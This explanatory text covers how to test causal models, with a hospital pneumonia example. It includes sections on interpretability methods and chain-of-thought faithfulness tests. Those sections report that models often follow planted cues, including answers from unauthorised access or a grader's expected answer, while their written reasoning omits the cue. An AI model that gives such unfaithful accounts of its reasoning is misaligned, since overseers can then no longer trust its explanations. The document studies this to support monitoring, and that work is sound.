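The easiest check uses the independences that a graph implies. If two variables have no arrow between them, they should be unrelated once the tester holds the right other variables fixed. The patients' graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it fits any death counts and can't fail this check. It becomes testable if the hospital adds a variable for whether the intensive care unit was full when the patient arrived, with an arrow to care and to nothing else. Among asthmatics on ordinary wards, the death rate should then be the same on full days as on other days. If severity is a hidden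 confounder, the rate will instead rise from 20% to 26% on full days, because the severe cases then go to ordinary wards too. With 100 patients from full days and 100 from other days, chance often produces a gap of about six points, so the tester would need closer to 1,000 of each.

This check can miss a causal arrow that points the wrong way. In the simplest case, given in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), if X and Y are correlated, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" fit the observations equally well. The check can also miss two influences that happen to cancel. A failed check doesn't show which assumption is wrong. For example, deaths could rise on full days because the staff are overworked.

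A negative control is a comparison for which the true effect must be zero. Intensive care can't change how often a patient was in hospital last year, so if asthmatics in intensive care had more earlier admissions than those on the wards, the two groups differed from the start. The tester can also replace the treatment with a placebo variable, one that can't affect the outcome. Suppose some asthmatics on the ordinary wards were on the waiting list for intensive care but never got a bed. Being on the list has no effect on survival, so if these patients die more often than others on the same wards, the doctors who wrote the list had noticed something that the records leave out. Negative controls detect only hidden causes that also affect the control. Earlier admissions, for example, may reflect long-term illness but not how fast a patient's breathing is getting worse.

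When the tester can't rule out a hidden cause, she can work out how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For the 800 asthmatics in intensive care, the benefit of that care is q − 5%. It disappears only if q is 5% or less, which would mean that on ordinary wards these patients would have died at no more than a quarter of the rate of the patients treated there. This is hard to believe, given that doctors sent them to intensive care. The claim that intensive care helps these asthmatics is therefore fairly safe. The figure of 20% is less secure, because q = 27.5% is quite believable and would change it to 26%. Such a sensitivity analysis can't show whether the hidden cause exists, and it misses other errors, such as unrecorded deaths after discharge.

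A stronger test is to predict the result of an intervention that the model's builders haven't seen. Suppose the hospital adds beds and sends 95% of asthmatics to intensive care instead of 80%. The three-variable model predicts 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, or about 58 deaths among 1,000 patients. If severity matters and the doctors give the new beds to the severe cases first, the correct figure is about 53. A difference of five deaths could easily be due to chance, so the wrong model would probably pass. Cutting intensive care to 20% of asthmatics would be a better test, because the model predicts 170 deaths and the correct figure is 196 if the doctors keep the beds for severe cases. A held-out intervention is a good test only if it changes the care of patients for whom the rival models make different predictions.

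In a randomised trial, a lottery replaces the doctors' choice, which removes every arrow into care, including those from causes that nobody has thought of. Tian and Pearl point out that comparing a trial with ordinary records tests whether the records were confounded. A death rate of 26% among asthmatics on ordinary wards in the trial would refute the as-if lottery. A trial can also refute the assumption that intensive care never kills a patient who would have lived on an ordinary ward. If that assumption were true, sending every asthmatic to intensive care couldn't raise their death rate above today's 8%. A rate of 12% among asthmatics sent to intensive care in a large trial would mean that the assumption is false or that the trial's patients came from a different population.

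A trial can still mislead if its patients are unlike the hospital's. If it excluded the most severe cases, as an ethics committee might insist, its figure would apply only to milder patients. A trial also may not show what happens when a policy applies to everyone, since nurses who can watch 20 extra patients may not be able to watch 200. And it doesn't show how the treatment works or which survivors would have died without it.

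### Causal models written by language models

A language model can write a causal graph for the pneumonia patients in seconds, and it may even include severity without being prompted. Testing this ability is difficult because many standard graphs have been public since the 1990s and the model may have memorized them.

Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4 for such recall. Given only a dataset's name and its list of variables, GPT-4 reproduced all the arrows of three small published graphs. Common sense could explain this result, since anyone might guess that smoking causes lung cancer. But for some datasets, GPT-4 also produced the full list of variables when given only the name, which reasoning can hardly explain.

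As a safeguard, they collected four graphs that experts had drawn in more recent studies. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the method finds, and is 1 for a perfect graph. A method based on a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, an old graph about lung disease, but 0.54 on a new graph of similar size about Alzheimer's disease. Combining the language model's arrows with a statistical analysis of data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. On the largest new graph, with 63 variables, no method scored above 0.07. These results come from models of GPT-4's generation. The "correct" Alzheimer's graph contains every arrow that at least two of five experts accepted, and the experts disagreed a good deal, so a low score on it partly reflects disputes among them.

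Later work confirms that recall varies from graph to graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano to list the arrows of five networks. The model reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly, but produced none of the correct arrows for a network about property investment. *DMCD* (2026) tested the language model it uses in several ways and found no evidence of memorised graphs, though a few prompts may not reveal everything a model has learned. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) generates new graphs with random shapes and fills them with real concepts from CauseNet, a collection of causal relations, so a model can't have seen the whole graph before, though it may have learned many of the individual arrows.

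Other benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions about causes described in a text. In *METER* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 82% of the questions about interventions correctly and 73% of those about counterfactuals, while people scored 93% and 91%.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) goes further by generating each test from scratch. A program samples a structural causal model, produces data from it, and has a language model write a story that fits the causal graph. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and an unmeasured soil property affects both their decision to irrigate and the erosion of their fields. The system under test gets the story and the data, and must run its own analysis. If the answer isn't identifiable from the graph, the only correct response is to abstain. This matters for a hospital because systems typically fail by confidently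 giving a number when the evidence doesn't support one.

Each system took an exam of 100 tasks three times. About 34 tasks in each run were marked right or wrong, including decisions to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of these, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, a single one changes a run's score by about three percentage points, but a 15-point lead is still large. Astra had no clear lead in numerical estimates, where its typical error was 0.084, against 0.080 for the open model GLM 5.3.

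The best systems, then, are now good at working out what follows from a causal story. But in CausalDS the story is known to be true, because the program checks it against the graph that produced the data. A hospital has no such guarantee. A system could correctly derive 20% from the three-variable graph and still be wrong because the graph omits severity. A high score is a reason to let the system propose graphs and do the calculations, but the hospital's graph still has to go through the tests above.

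### What a robust agent must have learned

A vendor might argue that its system must have learned what causes what, because it performs well at many different hospitals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that supports a version of this argument.

They consider an agent that makes a decision to maximise some payoff. Someone then intervenes on variables in the environment and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent still chooses optimally under every such change, and under every random mixture of them, one can reconstruct from its choices the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss very weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

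The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose a system must predict "will die" or "will live" for each asthmatic on an ordinary ward, and scores a point whenever it is right. It should predict "will live" as long as the risk of death is below 50%. A tester then tells the system that, in a simulation, she will change a random share s of the outcomes to "died". The total risk becomes s + (1 − s) × p, where p is the original risk. If the system switches its answer at s = 37.5%, then p must be 20%, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The tester can work out the whole model from many such switches.

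The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it can fail for a few finely balanced environments. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for predicting who will die, but not for choosing a patient's ward. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions but don't prove it. Finally, the agent must cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment, which is far more than doing well at 20 hospitals with similar admission policies.

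Richens and Everitt show that, when the assumptions hold, the agent's choices are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The user still has to extract that model by querying the agent under many described changes, and Richens and Everitt leave efficient ways of doing this to future work. Their simulations used environments with only two hidden yes-or-no variables. Whether a network contains an explicit causal model is a separate question, which requires experiments on the network.

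The harder problem is that the user must know that the agent is robust. In the example, the switch at 37.5% reveals the true risk only if the system chooses well on ordinary wards. A system that wrongly estimated the risk at 8% would switch at 45.7%, and the tester would extract the 8% by the same method. To tell the two systems apart, she needs outcomes from real interventions, which would test a causal model directly. The theorem is more useful for showing that a system lacks a causal model. If a system's predictions become much less accurate when a hospital changes its admission policy, as the asthma-only model's would, it hasn't learned the causal model that robustness requires.

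### Conditional forecasts and decision forecasts

The same confusion between seeing and doing arises when someone asks a forecasting system about a decision. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a blog post from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports two forecasts from Claude Opus 5 of the chance that AI would cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The chance was 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

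A policymaker could read this as a warning that a pause makes disaster about eight times as likely. But in its written reasoning, the system gave such a law only a 1.5% chance and assumed that Congress would pass it only after some major shock, which would also make the damages likely. The shock confounds the comparison, as severity does for the pneumonia patients. Both figures may be reasonable as conditional forecasts, but they don't estimate how a pause would change the risk of disaster.

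FutureSearch's remedy is a product it calls decision forecasts, meant for cases in which a specific person supplies the context and will soon make a decision that can't easily be reversed. Its example is a grant-maker deciding whether to fund an application. FutureSearch prompts the system to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome of each option separately, including how other people would react. The method doesn't use a causal graph or any adjustment. The pause doesn't meet the conditions for a decision forecast, and FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed that example.

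The question in the prompt is the right one, and the four conditions remove some common sources of confusion, but they don't guarantee a causal answer. A grant-maker may favour applicants who impressed her in conversation, and if she leaves this out of the context she gives the forecaster, it can still mistake the effect of her good judgement for the effect of the money. FutureSearch claims that the method appears to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but it bases this on the reasoning it has observed. The track record it cites is that of the underlying forecaster, and the post doesn't compare the causal forecasts with the results of real interventions.

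A foundation could make such a comparison with 200 borderline grant applications. It would get forecasts for each with and without the money, then choose 100 to fund by lottery. If the forecast chance of success is on average 30 percentage points higher with funding, the funded projects should succeed about 30 points more often than the others, give or take about seven.

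## Testing a causal account of the AI system's own computation

A lottery among grant applications can show that a system correctly forecast the effect of the money, but not how it arrived at the forecast. To learn how, researchers have to experiment on the network itself. This is easier in one respect than experimenting on patients. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a network, can repeat any run exactly and can change any part of the network at any moment. But people can't understand a forecast from a list of weights, so researchers have to propose a simpler account, such as "this part of the network holds the patient's ward", and test it.

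### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose two small networks both reproduce the death rates in the hospital's records. Each starts at 4% and adds 1 percentage point for asthma. For patients on an ordinary ward, it adds another 8 points if they don't have asthma and 15 if they do. In each network, a single unit, or neuron, deals with the ward. Its activation is the number it produces for a patient.

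In the "switch" network, the neuron's activation is 1 for an ordinary ward and 0 for intensive care, and a later step combines it with the patient's asthma to get the extra risk. In the "surcharge" network, the activation is already the extra risk (0, 8 or 15). Both networks give the same output for every patient, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing predictions with records.

According to the vendor, the neuron represents the patient's ward, and the network then looks up her risk from her ward and her asthma. This account is true of the switch network but false of the surcharge network.

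### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, label each input with the fact, train the probe on some of the inputs and test it on the rest. Here the neuron is above zero exactly when the patient is on an ordinary ward, so the probe would be perfectly accurate for both networks and can't test the vendor's account.

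*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three rungs to claims about what happens inside language models, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This evidence of association supports "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal". For example, an earlier layer might respond to violent words and affect both the activations that the probe reads and the refusal. Those words would then be a confounder, like the hidden severity of the patients' pneumonia.

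### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation, in which a researcher disables part of it and looks at what happens to the output.

As with deleted inputs, the result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing activation. If a woman with asthma is in intensive care, the switch neuron is already 0, so setting it to zero leaves her predicted risk at 5%, and the neuron looks irrelevant to her prediction. Setting it to its average over all patients, 0.74, raises her predicted risk to 5 + 0.74 × 15 = 16.1%, which makes the neuron look very important. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in practice, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with ones from other inputs gave completely conflicting results about the same neurons.

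Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another run. For the woman with asthma in intensive care, copying in the neuron's activation from a woman with asthma on an ordinary ward raises the prediction from 5% to 20% in both networks, so this patch can't distinguish them either.

To study refusal, a researcher could replace a layer's activations with ones from a prompt that the model refused. If the model then refuses more often, the result supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, it doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They make a similar point about steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. A direction that reliably makes the model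 refuse gives the researcher a way to control refusal, but it may still mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally use.

Patching can also make a component look necessary when it isn't. Suppose the switch network had two identical neurons and treated a patient as being on an ordinary ward if either neuron was 1. Copying a 1 into either of them would raise the woman's risk from 5% to 20%, so each is sufficient to change the prediction. But for a patient who really is on an ordinary ward, both neurons are already 1, so setting one of them to zero would change nothing, which shows that neither is necessary. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity.

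A counterfactual claim concerns a single prompt. Suppose a jailbreak got a harmful answer, and someone asks which change in the activations would have made the model refuse. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching alone can't answer this, because the answer also requires a structural model of whatever else determined that run and must stay fixed. This seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves, because a researcher can hold everything else fixed by rerunning the prompt with the same weights and random seed and changing one activation. The codebook that Joshi and colleagues wrote for a study of such claims lists patching on a single prompt as counterfactual evidence. Their objection is stronger for claims about concepts, such as "it would have refused if it had recognised the danger", because nobody can test that claim without knowing which activations amount to recognising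 danger.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the proposed account has to predict. The theory behind it, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out formally, treats the network and the account as two causal models and asks whether matching interventions have matching effects. For the vendor's account, the test goes as follows:

1. Write the account as a causal model with a named variable in the middle, here the ward.
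2. State the alignment, meaning which part of the network is supposed to hold that variable.
3. Choose a base patient and a source patient, and run the network on both.
4. Run the base patient again, with the neuron's activation copied from the source patient.
5. In the causal model, give the base patient the source patient's ward and work out her risk.
6. Check whether the two results agree.

Suppose the base patient is a woman with asthma in intensive care (5%) and the source is a woman without asthma on an ordinary ward (12%). The vendor's account predicts 20%, the rate for asthma on an ordinary ward, and the switch network returns 20%. The account is wrong for the surcharge network, which returns 4 + 1 + 8 = 13% because the activation it received was the extra risk of a patient without asthma.

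Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the account agree:

IIA = (1/|P|) × Σ over pairs (b, s) in P of 1[N(b; do(H ← H(s))) = A(b; do(Z ← Z(s)))]

P is the set of pairs tested, each with a base b and a source s. N is the network, and H is the part of it that the researcher patches. A is the account, and Z is its middle variable. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

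There are four kinds of patient, so there are 16 ordered pairs. The switch network agrees with the account on all 16 and scores 100%. The surcharge network fails in the four pairs where the source is on an ordinary ward and only one of the two patients has asthma, so it scores 12/16 = 75%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron with no effect would score 50%. It would agree with the account in the half of the pairs where both patients have the same kind of care, since the account predicts that the swap will change nothing in those pairs.

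*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example. A network with two true-or-false inputs gets all four combinations right. The causal account of the network has two middle variables, with 16 swaps each. The network's output differs from the account's prediction on six of the 32 swaps, so the accuracy over the swaps is 81.25%.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't determine which swaps to test. If the tester paired asthma patients only with each other, the surcharge network would score 100%. A reported accuracy therefore means little without the list of pairs.

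In a large network, a concept is often spread over many neurons that also do other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of these coordinates and rotating back. The tester doesn't need to know how the network represents the ward. As *PLOT* (2026) explains, an alignment used this way specifies where and how to intervene, not what each activation value means. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) says, researchers may call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. This holds even for a perfect score, and another alignment might fit just as well.

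### Circuits, and whether there is only one

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Researchers use circuit tracing to find these components and the order in which they act. Recent work often starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the output. Researchers build these graphs using transcoders, which are simpler substitutes trained to imitate parts of the network. Because the graph is built from substitutes, it is a hypothesis about the original network until an intervention on that network produces the predicted result.

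*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes one such finding by Arora and colleagues. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This is good evidence that the neurons can affect the answer, but it doesn't show how many of them are necessary or whether separate parts of a group could each be sufficient.

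In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation. They used small networks trained on toy tasks so that they could list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of the network equally well. The network with two identical switch neurons is a simple case of this, since either neuron alone gives the right answer for every patient.

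This weakens the claim in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that such an analysis determines how a network in fact achieves its behaviour. The analysis may rule out many accounts and still leave several. We can't infer from toy networks how many rival circuits a large language model contains. But researchers can't list all the candidates in a large model, so the absence of known rivals is weak evidence that a circuit is unique. Chen and colleagues, whose work the same 2026 preprint summarises, found circuits with different structures that were all faithful and sparse for one task.

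Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a correct account even if several accounts pass every test. A network that generalises to new cases has picked up regularities from its training data, and its internal steps form what they call an "ur-explanation" of its outputs. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. The vendor's account is therefore behaviourally faithful to both pneumonia networks but explanatorily faithful only to the switch network.

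The definition is useful because it gives researchers something to be right or wrong about, but it doesn't give them a way to choose between summaries that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the ur-explanation is unique, but the footnote for their argument has a broken reference. The full record of activations in a given run is unique, but anything short enough for a person to understand leaves out most of that record, and different summaries can leave out different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this, since they say the best explanation depends on how much precision the reader wants and on the concepts she already has.

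They also adapt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and patching the activations must be able to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. A researcher could check these with a probe, an ablation and a patch. The conditions are useful but lenient, because the surcharge neuron meets all three for "ordinary ward" even though it encodes the extra risk instead.

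These methods explain only a single network, but a hospital may buy a system in which a language model searches the records, runs other programs and checks its own draft. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an account of the network may not explain what the whole system does.

### Claims worded more strongly than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often papers on model internals make claims that their methods don't support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers (a note on their data files lists 57) and compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung that its wording suggests. Saying that activation patching found "the circuit" is one rung too strong, because patching is an intervention and "the" implies that no other circuit would do. Saying that a probe shows a model "encodes" something is two rungs too strong.

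Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The share of such claims averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on applied systems.

These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the annotation under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 on the rung of the method but only 0.56 on the wording. When Opus 4.5 repeated the work with a single fixed prompt, its rate fell to 41.9%. The rate ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the seven models.

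The rules also counted a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A researcher could follow the checklist, write "the model encodes refusal" after training a probe, and still have a gap of two rungs between claim and evidence under the codebook. Joshi and colleagues also classify interchange interventions as interventional evidence in the codebook but counterfactual evidence in the checklist.

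The study is good evidence that strong wording is common in this field, but not of the exact rate. It provides little evidence about whether the findings are correct, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper they use as an example was worded too strongly, but several groups had replicated its results. A buyer would do better to ask what the researchers did to the network than to rely on verbs such as "encodes" and "represents".

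### A planted cue as a worked test

Other studies plant a cue in a prompt and check whether the model's written explanation mentions it. In the preprint *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) instead asks whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the cue.

The experiment added a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, and a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, choose it 29.7 points more often. When the models then had to explain the answer, Qwen3-8B's explanations attributed it to the cue in 6.4% of items, and the other three models' explanations did so in 1.8% or fewer.

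When an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the model may have made up the explanation from the answer alone, or it may have used the cue while writing the explanation without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of internal evidence and compared each with a control that lacked the specific information in the cue.

Finding that a few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation would support a causal account. Some components matter for producing any text at all, so the test compared the top components with a random set of the same type from the same layers. The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, short of the required factor of 2. The effect was also too small relative to its spread.

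Patching activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes the explanation, but almost any foreign activation might do that. The control was therefore a patch from a run in which the cue named a different wrong option. In a first attempt, the patch with the original cue moved the model's word probabilities by 0.194 and the patch with the other cue moved them by 0.189, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue in the prompt. Part of these shifts came from misaligned word positions. With the alignment corrected, the difference between the cues was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The patches had a general effect, but there was no sign that it depended on what the cue said.

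The main test was a search for a direction in the activations that tracks which option the cue named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions predicted new items with an R² of 0.95, accounting for 95% of the variation between cues. Erasing the relevant direction moved the explanation's first-word probabilities by 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and it was larger than the effect of a random direction with the same typical geometry, a result after which many studies would have stopped testing.

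Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which option each cue named. Erasing a scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The result failed the rule fixed before the test, which required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%. But the scrambled directions are still mixtures of real differences between cues, so they may carry some information about the cue. This makes the control strict, and failing it is weaker evidence against use than it may seem.

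One result passed, in Llama-3.2-1B, where Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. This edit had 0.047% of the effect of actually changing the cue, and edits along scrambled directions had only 16 to 23% of the edit's effect. But the edit along the cue direction altered the activations about three times as much as the scrambled edits and twelve times as much as the random ones, so its larger effect may be due to its size rather than its direction. Changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the answer under discussion, so the effect may reflect agreement rather than which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh reports both problems alongside the pass and doesn't adjust the rule afterwards.

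If a control fails, the test hasn't established that the model uses the cue, but the model may still use it. The main test altered one direction at one word position in one layer. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which is probably close to the cue's own words and may not be where the model uses it. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so later layers could still read it directly. The unit of measurement is the shift in the explanation's first-word probabilities when the cue itself changes but the answer stays the same. This shift suggests that the cue influences the explanation by some route, which the experiments didn't identify.

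Eftekharizadeh recommends three checks for any experiment of this kind: comparing patches that carry different information, scrambling the labels, and measuring the size of the edits. A hospital could ask a vendor for all three. If the vendor claims that a direction represents the patient's ward, editing along that direction should change the predicted risk much more than an equally large edit along a direction fitted to shuffled ward labels.

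### A checklist for matching claim to method

Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist that they ask researchers to fill in. Researchers write down what they measured, which rung their method reaches, which rung their claim requires, and whether the method reaches high enough. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. The table adapts the checklist to the pneumonia example and adds the controls discussed above.

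| Claim about the network | Evidence to ask for | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "The ward is decodable from this layer" | A probe that works on new patients | Does a probe trained on scrambled labels do much worse? |
| "Changing this neuron changes the predicted risk" | Ablation or patching | Which replacement value did the researchers use, and does another one give the same result? |
| "This neuron affects the risk because of the ward" | Patches from patients who differ only in their ward | Do patches from patients on the same ward have less effect, with edits of similar size? |
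| "The network needs this neuron" | Ablation on the patients in question | Do the results hold for several replacement values, and could a spare component hide the neuron's role? |
| "The network looks up the risk from ward and asthma" | Interchange interventions | Which pairs did they test, and what would an unused neuron score? |
| "This is the circuit for the prediction" | All of the above, and a search for rival circuits | How many candidates did they examine, and how many passed? |
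| "She would have got 20% if this neuron had been 1" | A second run on her record with only that neuron changed | Did the input, the weights and the random seed stay the same? |

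## Testing whether a written explanation reports what produced the prediction

Experiments on neurons require access to the network's weights. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet usually gets only a prediction and some text. It can still test whether the text is faithful by changing the model's input or the text it generates and checking what happens to the prediction.

### Text before the answer and text after it

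A model writes a post hoc explanation after it answers. The doctor receives "8%" and asks why, and the model writes a paragraph based on the conversation so far, which now includes the 8%. A chain of thought is text that the model writes before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to write one, and it may be thousands of words long. The user may see all of it, a summary or nothing.

Neither a post hoc explanation nor a chain of thought necessarily reports what produced the prediction. The model writes a post hoc explanation after predicting 8%, so the explanation can't have caused the prediction and can at best describe how the model made it. The model may instead write what a doctor would expect to read about asthma. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because each word becomes an input for the words that follow. But the model also computes in its layers before it writes each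 word, so it can reach 8% there and then write steps that lead to 8%.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true requires separate tests. The statement "This hospital sends most asthmatics to intensive care" is true, but it is an unfaithful explanation of the asthma-only model's prediction.

Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 42 medical AI papers and found that 16 treated chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

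### The planted-cue test

The tester gives the model a reason for its answer that she knows about, and checks whether the text acknowledges it:

1. Run the model on a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, such as "The consultant puts her risk below 10%", and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the cue.
4. Count how many of these texts acknowledge the cue.

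faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose text acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that changed to match the cue)

Some answers would have changed without the cue, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the tester runs one patient's record 100 times without the consultant's note, and the model puts her risk below 10% in 10 of the runs. With the note, it does so in 40 runs. At least 30 of those 40 answers, or 75%, are then due to the note. This is the lower limit that Tian and Pearl derived for the chance that intensive care would have saved a patient who died. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of correction:

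score = min(share of the cue-matching answers whose text blames the cue / minimum share due to the cue, 1)

If 24 of the 40 texts give the note as a reason, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. This is an upper limit, because some of the 24 texts may belong to answers that the model would have given anyway. The true share of note-driven answers whose text gives the note as a reason could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that whether the cue caused a particular answer is a counterfactual question, and nobody observes the same run both with and without the cue.

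The tester should also use one batch of runs to choose her cases and another to score them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that using the same runs for both would favour cases in which chance had exaggerated the cue's effect.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added misleading patterns to the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers moved towards the suggested ones, but their chains of thought didn't mention the suggestions.

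In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In relative terms, the rate was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1 on the harder of two question sets than on the easier one.

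Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the wrong answer in the cue. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the kind of cue and on who did the judging:

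| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

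The professor's cue ranks as either the second least acknowledged or the most acknowledged, depending on how acknowledgement is measured. The keyword search accepts any text that mentions what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. A text can mention the belief and then give an argument that doesn't depend on it. A hospital that asks a vendor for a faithfulness rate therefore needs to know what counted as an acknowledgement.

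The choice of judge may also explain part of the 2025 result. For DeepSeek-R1, Young got 74.8% rather than the original 39%, though with more explicit cues. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study from Redwood Research, also failed to reproduce the 39% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the figure was close to 39%, and nobody has established which judge is right.

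The Redwood study covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had written in some reports on its models that newer models no longer used such cues enough for the test to work, but every Claude model in the study still followed some of them. All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a correct cue than a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether a model used a correct cue, because the model may have worked out the answer itself. The gap was still 19 points after the study excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without the cue.

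This matters for the hospital because a consultant's note is usually right. A test that uses only wrong notes will probably overestimate how often the text acknowledges the notes doctors write.

The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues fairly often but rarely acknowledged them. However, users of these models, like users of the newest Claude models, see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit an acknowledgement in the original. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the human author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

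A doctor who reads only a model's final answers would see far fewer mentions of the cue than one who reads its chains of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### When the text leaves out the cue

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the planted-cue test were faithful according to other tests. The paper also reports that models acknowledged cues far more often, up to 90% in some settings, when they were allowed to generate more text.

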